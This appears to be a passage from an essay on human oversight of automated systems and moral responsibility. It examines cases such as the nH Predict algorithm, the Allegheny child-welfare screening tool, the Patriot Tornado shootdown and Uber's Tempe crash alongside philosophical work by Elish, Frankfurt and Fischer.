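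Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. This standard is too generous because it would count the last three blocks as successes. The participants beat the AI in those blocks, but patients would have been better off without the AI. A hospital deciding how to use such a system should compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. The participants failed that test in every block, including the first, where they scored 81% and the AI scored 90%.

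The sample limits how far these results apply to hospitals. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and fewer than a quarter were experienced doctors. Participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling. The study found no effect of experience, but it included so few experienced doctors that it could have missed a modest one. Doctors in hospitals can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. But they work under time pressure, and most AI systems fail less obviously than one that is wrong every time.

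A participant who said afterwards "the AI misled me" would be describing the experiment fairly. The participant controlled the final answer but had false information about how far to trust the advice, so they met the control condition for moral responsibility, but it is doubtful whether they met the epistemic condition. The researchers point out that a hospital that sees thousands of results is much better placed to know that its system has begun to fail than a doctor who sees ten.

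### A nursing-home stay with a predicted end

Insurance staff can know that a prediction is wrong for a particular patient and still find it hard to act on it. In the United States, many older people get their public health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans, which pay for nursing home stays while patients recover from an injury or illness. The company naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managed many of these stays and used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need.

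Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, investigated the algorithm in *Denied by AI* (2023) and later articles. One case involved an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, whose plan, run by another insurer, used naviHealth. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day the plan stopped paying, although she was in pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge later decided that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of further treatment.

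On paper, two professionals could prevent a bad estimate from ending a patient's care. The first was a case manager, often a nurse or therapist by training, who supplied information about the patient's condition and home life. nH Predict compared the patient with millions of earlier ones and produced an expected length of stay. The case manager then followed the patient's progress as the predicted date approached. The second was a medical director, a physician, who had to make any decision to refuse further payment.

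Ross and Herman reported in November 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm projected. The company tightened this target to 1% for 2023. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One former case manager told the reporters that she had wanted to be an advocate for patients but had come to see herself as making money for the company.

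For a projected stay of 16.6 days, a 3% target allowed a difference of about 12 hours, and a 1% target about 4 hours. Nursing homes charge by the day, so even if the estimate was badly wrong, a case manager held to 1% for each patient could not have allowed this patient one extra day without missing the target. If the company applied the target to the average of a whole caseload, the case manager could have allowed the extra day, but would have had to send another patient home early to stay within the target.

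UnitedHealth disputes this account. It says it uses nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that physicians make every decision to deny care.

The company's reply and the reporters' account could both be true. A physician can sign every refusal while the target influences which cases reach them, when the cases arrive and what the case manager recommends. A medical director who almost always agreed with a recommendation based on the projection would score close to zero on Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility. To find out how much these physicians contributed to the decisions, an investigator would need to know how often they gave patients more time than the algorithm had projected, and what happened to those who did so often.

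### What the court has decided

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients, among others, sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They alleged that the company had let the algorithm replace physicians' judgement, knowing that it was often wrong. The complaint put the algorithm's error rate at over 90%, based on the share of appeals against refusals that patients won.

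That figure cannot be the algorithm's error rate, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so. These successful appeals are good evidence that the insurer refused some people care they were entitled to, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many of the other patients should have stayed longer.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, holding that federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract with policyholders and failed to deal with them in good faith. The contract claim could proceed because UnitedHealth had told policyholders in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court can judge whether it kept that promise without deciding what Medicare requires. The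 ruling made no finding about how the company used nH Predict.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that in 2020 UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, refused 10.9% of requests for advance approval of care after a hospital stay. In 2022 it refused 22.7%. The lawsuit, by contrast, concerns patients who had already begun treatment. The rise is consistent with the company becoming stricter, but it does not show what part the algorithm played.

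If the former employees' account is accurate, a case manager who says "I had no real choice" is describing a real loss of freedom. She knew the patient and had the skill to see that the estimate was wrong. But unlike the benefits official whose screen offers no way to alter a decision, she could have recommended more days and risked her job, and some people would say that she should have. The managers who set the target did not have her excuse, because no one had given them a target that prevented them from choosing a looser one.

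### Screeners who had heard the call

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at resisting wrong outputs. Screeners on the county's hotline take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. The score estimates the risk of serious later events, chiefly that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and only a supervisor can approve an exception.

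For a time, a technical fault caused the software to compute some of the model's inputs incorrectly, so child-welfare screeners saw scores that were higher or lower than the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff followed the miscalculated scores less often than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

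This result could have arisen without anyone spotting an error. A screener who ignored the score and judged families reasonably well on her own would still agree with correct scores more often than with faulty ones, because the correct scores were closer to the truth. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so staff were not ignoring it altogether. They seem to have given the score some weight while allowing other information to outweigh it.

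A score was "wrong" in this study if it differed from what the model should have calculated. The study therefore does not show how well staff handled scores that were calculated correctly but misjudged a family. The fault also arose by accident rather than in a controlled experiment, so the families with faulty scores may have differed from the others in ways that influenced the staff's decisions. Even so, the study provides rare evidence from real work that people can avoid acting on a computer's mistakes.

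Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's hotline workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). Workers said they relied on details from the call that the model did not have. They also knew that the model predicted events over two years, while they were worried about whether a child was safe now. The county had told them little about how the model reached its scores, so they worked out patterns by comparing scores across the cases they saw.

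The same workers described pressure to agree with the score. Some believed that managers monitored how often they departed from it and would question them if they did so too often. This pressure was similar to that at naviHealth but much weaker, and the screeners still disagreed with about a third of the scores, according to Carnegie Mellon University research that the Associated Press reported in 2022.

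Their disagreement also affected whom the county investigated. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), examined four years of decisions. If the county had followed the model every time, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9. The difference shows that the screeners contributed substantially to the outcome, though it does not prove that their individual decisions were better. County officials dismissed the comparison as hypothetical because the model never decides alone.

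All of this research describes the tool as it used to be. In late 2018 the county replaced the version that produced the faulty scores with a rebuilt model, and the interviews are more than four years old. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints that it might discriminate against families with disabilities. Oregon decided in 2022 to stop using a tool inspired by Allegheny's.

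### What the screeners had that the others lacked

The screeners knew they had information that the model lacked. If a screener had just heard a caller describe a child's injuries and the score was low, a good explanation was that the model had no information from the call. The physicians had only the recording, which the AI had supposedly analysed as well. When a physician and the AI disagreed, the physician had no particular reason to think the AI had missed something, and its high stated accuracy suggested that it had not. Independent information therefore helps people recognise errors, although making an independent judgement first did not help the physicians in the same way in the heart-sound trial.

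Case managers at naviHealth could get independent information about patients' pain, weakness and living arrangements, and by the former employees' account they often knew that a patient was not ready to leave. This was not enough to override the output, because their employer would not accept their judgment.

| | Physicians in the trial | naviHealth case managers | Allegheny screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
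| Information of their own | None beyond the AI's | The patient's progress | The phone call |
| Authority to override | Complete | Could recommend more days | Needed a supervisor for the highest scores |
| Cost of disagreeing | None | Reportedly discipline or dismissal | Reportedly questions from managers |
| Kind of evidence | Randomised experiment | Journalism and a lawsuit | Case records and interviews |

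The physicians could reject any recommendation without asking anyone, yet they accepted two in five of the wrong ones in the last block. The screeners had less authority and needed a supervisor's permission for the overrides that mattered most, but they still made them. Asking a supervisor may have helped by giving a screener who had doubts someone to discuss the case with, although De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this.

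These comparisons are suggestive at best. The screeners faced a limited number of faulty scores, while the AI in the heart-sound trial ended up wrong every time. The accounts of naviHealth come largely from former employees and people suing the company, and a study of its case records might show that staff overrode the algorithm more often than those accounts suggest. Still, a loan officer's position can be judged the same way. If he sees only the figures the software has already used, he is in the physicians' position. If he has met the baker and seen her order book, he has grounds to disagree, provided the bank does not count his disagreements against him.

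### How responsible such workers feel

These findings don't show how responsible the workers felt. The heart-sound results cover confidence and trust, and the Allegheny records show what staff decided. A physician can be unsure of a diagnosis and still feel fully answerable for it. Researchers would have to measure felt responsibility and actual control in the same workplace to compare them, and few studies come close to doing so.

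In *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024), the information systems researcher Ryad Titah warns that AI diminishes users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. Two of the studies behind the article examined what influences a driver's decision to take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over if something went wrong. Their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over.

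Respondents in that study nevertheless said, on the whole, that they accepted responsibility when operating such a car. Titah's suggestion that many users may feel encouraged to shun the responsibility to intervene does not follow from these answers. The more worrying reading is that people can sincerely accept responsibility while neglecting to do what it requires. Titah and his collaborators describe the research as still in progress, and drivers' stated intentions do not measure how responsible people feel in actual workplaces.

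In *Understanding the AI responsibility gap*, Felix Kares (2025) examined how far software developers and graduate students hand over responsibility and stop thinking actively when they use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for work-related tasks. Two further studies, one using a simulated medical diagnosis, looked at the influence of trust, perceived control and the way people process information. Kares concludes that shifting responsibility onto AI is a cognitive and motivational matter as well as a structural and legal one.

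That conclusion is plausible for people who are free to check the output and choose not to, but an employer would be wrong to apply it to everyone. A case manager who risks dismissal for each extra day of care may feel less responsible because she correctly understands how little freedom her job gives her. Encouraging her to engage more closely with the algorithm's output would not help her patients.

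Some employees seem to claim more of a decision than they contributed. Recruiting News Network's *When employees are held accountable for AI generated decisions* describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that included more than six years at a large German bank. Employees rarely passed an AI's output on to customers, managers or colleagues unchanged. They reinterpreted, reshaped and sometimes hid it to protect their credibility and professional role. How they did so depended largely on whom they answered to.

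The study observed behaviour and did not measure how responsible anyone felt, but it complicates Cummings's picture of people who use the computer to avoid responsibility. An adviser who presents a machine's recommendation as his own expertise gets credit for a judgement he may not have made if it turns out well, and is the only person the customer has reason to blame if it turns out badly. What workers say about their part in a decision can therefore depend on who is listening. A loan officer might tell an angry applicant that the software refused her and tell his manager that he had assessed the file himself. Researchers who recorded only one of those conversations would be misled about how responsible he felt.

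## Two accidents and who was blamed for them

After a fatal accident, investigators can check operators' accounts of their part in it against system logs, written rules and sometimes video. Official investigators have examined two accidents in which a person was supposed to be the last check on an automated system. They cleared the operators in one, and a court convicted the operator in the other.

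### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns that Cummings describes took place in 2003, not 2004 as she writes. The aircraft were a British Tornado with a crew of two and an American F/A-18 with a single pilot. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. Its findings, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), differ in important ways from Cummings's account.

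The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot crew, on watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles, began to track it. As it descended, its flight path met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and a symbol on the crew's radar indicated that one was coming straight at them. Friendly aircraft automatically answer an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado did not reply. The crew fired, believing they were defending themselves.

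According to the British board, the missile crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and they launched the missile themselves. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The ten-second veto that Cummings describes may apply to the F/A-18 shootdown, which the board did not investigate, or to another way of operating the system.

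The crew had little reason to wait, because the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than the weapons Iraq had, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Some of the unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and knew less than usual about which aircraft were nearby.

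Cummings also criticises the displays, but the board's eight contributory factors do not include display design. The symbol was clear enough, but the computer had misclassified the aircraft. The Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A clearer display of the same symbol would not have saved the Tornado, though a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace might have.

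The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

The British board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but criticised those rules as too weak to protect friendly aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that nobody had been charged or disciplined. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

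American officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment. The British board agreed that this contributed, but five of the eight factors it identified concerned the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and firing doctrine, the unit's isolation and its IFF procedures.

Clearing the crew seems fair. They could have held fire, so they had some control, but they had good reason to think that waiting could kill them and no easy way to find out they were wrong. The people who chose the criteria and wrote the rules had far longer to think than the minute the crew had. The published findings include criticism of their work but do not identify them.

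### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

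The car, a modified Volvo, did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The safety driver had to watch both the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which a second employee had done until the autumn of 2017. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

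The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classes her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
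| 1.5 | It classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classes her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer away |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

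Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but it did not alert the driver when the wait began. If, after that second, the maximum braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, the car would not brake hard even to soften the impact. The driver had to notice the danger without help, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

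Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the system would have performed.

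Phone records showed that the driver was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

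Uber banned drivers from using phones and could dismiss them for doing so. It filmed them but rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest, so managers knew that drivers sometimes used their phones. The company had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

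The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures to keep them alert. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame, so "probable cause" is not a judgement about who deserves punishment.

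The criminal justice system does make that judgement. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

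Her first detailed case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had to infer one crucial water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. Managers had also tolerated weeks of trouble with a filter that eventually set off the accident.

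Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she argues that attention to their mistakes hid the part played by the designers, managers and regulators.

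Testing for a moral crumple zone therefore means comparing the blame the operator received with the control they had, and comparing the operator with everyone else who had control. An operator who made a real mistake can still be in a moral crumple zone if people with more control escape blame.

The official findings in both countries cleared the Patriot crew, although they were the people closest to the accident. The Tornado case is therefore less an example of operators taking the blame for a system's failure than of nobody in particular answering for a badly prepared system.

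The Tempe driver is a harder case for Elish's argument. She had little influence over the software, but she could have braked, and the NTSB's estimate suggests she would probably have had time if she had been watching. She was blamed for failing to watch, which was something she could control. The treatment of Uber's engineers and managers supports Elish much better. They decided that the car would delay braking, that Volvo's system would be off and that the driver would work alone, and none of them faced charges.

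Uber's later changes are good evidence of how much control the company had. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and installed cameras that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Some of these changes took engineering work, but the company could have kept the second employee and checked its recordings all along.

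### Can a careless operator hide behind a bad design?

Critics of Elish's idea could object that a badly designed job does not excuse someone who makes no attempt to do it. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods, which is a good excuse for a driver whose mind wanders. But the Tempe driver set up her phone before the trip and streamed a show throughout, and anyone can follow a rule against watching television at the wheel.

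The NTSB describes her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully as it proves reliable. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that she had completed the same route 73 times. The two descriptions are compatible. Complacency may explain why streaming a show seemed safe to her, but it does not mean she was unable to stop.

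Uber had already caught 18 of its drivers using their phones, so it could predict that others would do the same. That makes the company more to blame, but it doesn't make the driver any less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that people have to divide between them.

The objection is convincing about this driver, but it does not justify the design of her job. A conscientious driver who lost concentration for the same five seconds would probably have hit Herzberg too, because the car gave no useful warning. Convicting that driver while the company went uncharged would have been a much clearer case of a moral crumple zone.

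The Patriot crew and the Tempe driver both relied too heavily on automation. In both cases a different action would probably have prevented the deaths, which makes each fully pivotal by the counterfactual measure that Douer and Meyer describe. The verdicts differed partly because the crew had followed the Army's instructions to trust the system, while the driver had broken Uber's instructions not to.

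An employer can exploit this by writing rules that few people could keep. A bank might require its loan officers to read every file in full, then give them forty files to clear before lunch. After a mistaken refusal, it could point out that the officer had broken the rule. The phone ban was reasonable, but an instruction to stay fully alert for hours with nothing to do is closer to the bank's rule.

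### How people divide responsibility between a human and an AI

Two accidents cannot show whether people generally tend to blame the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or another person. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake.

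Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two, with higher numbers assigning more to the human. In some versions they judged an employee in the story, and in others they imagined being the employee. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Experiment | Who participants judged | Teamed with AI | Teamed with a person | d |
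|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI. The results for observers come only from the second experiment and half of the fourth. When participants judged themselves, they were imagining a mistake, and accepting responsibility for discrimination that never happened had no consequences for them.

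Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as confined by its instructions and role, and so see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, but these ratings statistically accounted for less than half of the effect, 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI increased the human's share of responsibility. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit a judgement they had already made.

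If only one member of a team can understand that discrimination is wrong and refuse to take part, it is sensible to expect more from that member. The paper is therefore too strict in arguing that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split, on the grounds that nothing in the story singled out either team member. But the stories did not establish that the human could override the AI, and participants who assumed so may have been crediting the human with control that a real loan officer would lack.

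These results may be compatible with the Belgian experiments, in which cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them, because the comparisons were different. The Belgian experiments compared cadets' ratings with an AI to their ratings when they decided alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. People may feel less responsible with an AI than they do alone, but more responsible than they would with a colleague to share the blame.

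Nyilasy and colleagues cite other experiments (Dietvorst et al., 2015; Gill, 2020; Crolic et al., 2022) as evidence that people are quick to "blame the bot" when something goes wrong. They argue that such research mostly treats the human and the machine as separate, or the human as merely receiving the machine's output, while their own participants judged a joint decision. People who blame a machine may also blame the person working with it.

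People are more likely to excuse someone when they can see what constrained them. Nyilasy and colleagues cite earlier research in which people placed less blame on someone who was coerced, followed orders or had a narrow role. They suggest that the effect they found might reverse if participants learned that the human had to follow a set procedure, or that the AI had broad authority, but they have not tested this. The idea fits the official treatment of the Patriot crew, whose orders and training were on record. By the same reasoning, a loan officer would be more likely to be excused if his bank kept a record of how much time he had and what happened when he disagreed with the software.

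Another limitation, which matters for Elish's argument, is that the sliders let participants divide responsibility only between the two team members. Any responsibility they took away from the AI went to the human, and they could not assign any to the bank that had put the team together or the company that had built the software. Someone who thought that software cannot be responsible for anything, and that the bank was mainly at fault, would still have had to move the slider towards the employee. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, participants rated the overseer, the AI and its developer separately, which is a better way to test whether people blame the operator instead of the organisation or blame both.

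## Whether less control means less moral responsibility

The experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues measured how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI, but not how they ought to. Many people would say that an overseer deserves less blame than someone who decides alone, and they could defend that view with a short argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow.
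2. Automation takes some of this control and knowledge away from the overseer.
3. Therefore, the overseer is less responsible for the outcome than someone who made the same decision without automation.

Few philosophers would reject the opening premise, which combines the control and epistemic conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that the two conditions together are also enough for praise or blame.

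Even if responsibility requires control, an overseer who loses some control may keep enough to be fully responsible. Similarly, a driver whose eyesight gets slightly worse but who still passes the eyesight test is as entitled to drive as before. The argument that automation reduces an overseer's responsibility therefore needs a further premise, either that automation leaves the overseer with less than the minimum control required or that responsibility shrinks gradually as control does.

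The gradual version is plausible for blame. It is reasonable to blame someone less for a mistake if they had four seconds to decide than if they had an afternoon. But blame does not shrink in proportion to causal responsibility, so a low score on Douer and Meyer's formula is not in itself an excuse. The twentieth member of a gang of robbers may add almost nothing to its chances of success, but he still deserves far more than a twentieth of the blame.

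Whether automation takes away control and knowledge depends on the job. A child-welfare screener can learn something new from a score that summarises years of county records. Opaque software seems to be the clearest case of lost knowledge, but doctors also prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work, relying on trials that show how often the drugs help and harm. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes a doctor who receives a cancer diagnosis from an AI without knowing how the AI reached it or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. She mainly needs a similar record of how often the AI is wrong about patients like hers. Her ignorance is a good excuse if the hospital never gave her that record, but a poor one if she had it and never opened it.

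The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act". *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies the term to a radiologist who defers to an opaque system, and argues that medical staff will be culpably ignorant of something whether or not they use the system. They lose insight into the reasons for a diagnosis if they use it, and are left with human error and bias if they don't. This account makes it too easy to be blameworthy. A radiologist who would lack some knowledge either way can be at fault only for choosing the worse option or for not finding out what she could.

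### The only button on the screen

Control seems to require an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects everyday excuses such as "I had no choice" with the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. If that principle is true, anyone with only one option has an excuse.

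Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if he could not have done otherwise. He imagined a man called Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons, and whom someone then threatens with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts out of fear, he is not responsible for the action. But suppose he would have given in to the threat, yet acts only because of his earlier decision. Frankfurt thought the threat then makes no difference to his responsibility.

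A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and can predict what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide on it and do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he did what he would have done if Black had never existed, so it would be odd to excuse him. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do what Black does would work as well in the example.

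Frankfurt proposed instead that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. This makes the excuse depend on why the person acted. Suppose the bank's screen offers only "refuse" for applicants below a certain score, and a case stays open until someone clicks. One loan officer thinks the baker is a good risk and clicks because there is nothing else to click. Another dislikes lending in the baker's part of town and would have refused her anyway. Both can truthfully say that the system gave them no choice, but only the officer who wanted to approve the loan has an excuse. Frankfurt calls it disingenuous to plead a lack of alternatives when the person knows that this was not why they acted.

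It is hard to establish why someone acted, as Frankfurt admits about Jones, who was threatened. A bank would have to look at how the two officers decided similar cases when they had both buttons, or at whether either of them told anyone that the refusal was wrong.

Philosophers still disagree about these cases. Some defenders of the original principle point out that Jones could have begun to decide differently, which would have made Black intervene. John Martin Fischer, who has developed Frankfurt's idea for decades, replies that such a "flicker of freedom" is too slight to be the basis of responsibility. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is by a compatibilist, someone who thinks people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists have reason to welcome Frankfurt's conclusion, but this one says his stories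 should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view.

This dispute matters less for overseers than for the theory of free will, because nearly every employee has alternatives much larger than a flicker. The officer with one button can leave the case open, complain to his manager or resign. How much blame he deserves depends on how harsh the consequences of these alternatives would be for him. The threats Frankfurt describes are so harsh that any reasonable person would give in. Dismissal may be that harsh for an insurance case manager who supports a family on her pay, but much less so for one who could find similar work within a week. Less harsh consequences reduce the blame without removing it.

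### Guiding a decision without being able to change it

Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza kept the link between responsibility and control by distinguishing two kinds of control. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) gives the example of a driver who turns right in the ordinary way. The driver has guidance control because he actually steers the car to the right, and regulative control because he has the power to steer it elsewhere.

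Now suppose the steering has a hidden fault that would have made the car go right in exactly the same way if he had tried to turn left. He does not try, the steering works normally and he turns right as before. He still has guidance control but not regulative control. The same would be true of a learner in a car with dual controls, if the instructor was ready to steer right but never had to. Fischer holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control.

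A person has guidance control of an action only if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. The first condition rules out hypnosis and secret manipulation of the brain. To test the second, we imagine the same kind of process operating in a situation where the person has good reason to act differently, and ask whether they would. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, sets out three standards. Under *strong* responsiveness, the person would act differently whenever there was sufficient reason to. Under *weak* responsiveness, they would do so in at least one possible case. Fischer chooses a *moderate* standard, which adds to the weak one a requirement that the person recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.

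The strong standard would excuse too many people, including someone who sees what they should do but is too lazy to do it. The moderate standard would not excuse an officer merely because he clicked "refuse" all morning on autopilot, without reading anything. If he would have stopped for a warning that the file belonged to a different applicant, or for a name he recognised, his habit responds to reasons and he still has control over the click. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, see no problem in supposing that unreflective habits can meet this standard.

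He also needs control over what the click leads to. Fischer adds a second test for consequences: a different movement must have led to a different result, provided that nothing stepped in which did not step in on the actual occasion. This allows us to distinguish two systems that would look the same to the baker:

- *The backup.* The officer's click decides the case, but if he had clicked "approve", head-office software would have changed it to a refusal. He clicked "refuse", so the software never intervened. We set the intervention aside, and he has guidance control of the refusal.
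- *The dummy button.* The software sends the refusal whatever he clicks, and the click only closes the window. He controls the click but not the refusal.

Neither officer could have got the baker her loan. But an officer who knowingly refused a good applicant would be responsible for the refusal under the backup system, though not with the dummy button. An investigator therefore has to find out how the decision was made, as well as whether the officer could have changed it.

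### Overrides that would not have worked

An overseer's failure is usually an omission, such as not pressing the override. Fischer discusses an example in which John sees a child struggling in the sea and cannot be bothered to help. Unknown to John, the child would have drowned before he could get there. In another version, sharks would have eaten John on the way. Fischer concludes that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, since he could not have done so. John may still be responsible for deciding not to try.

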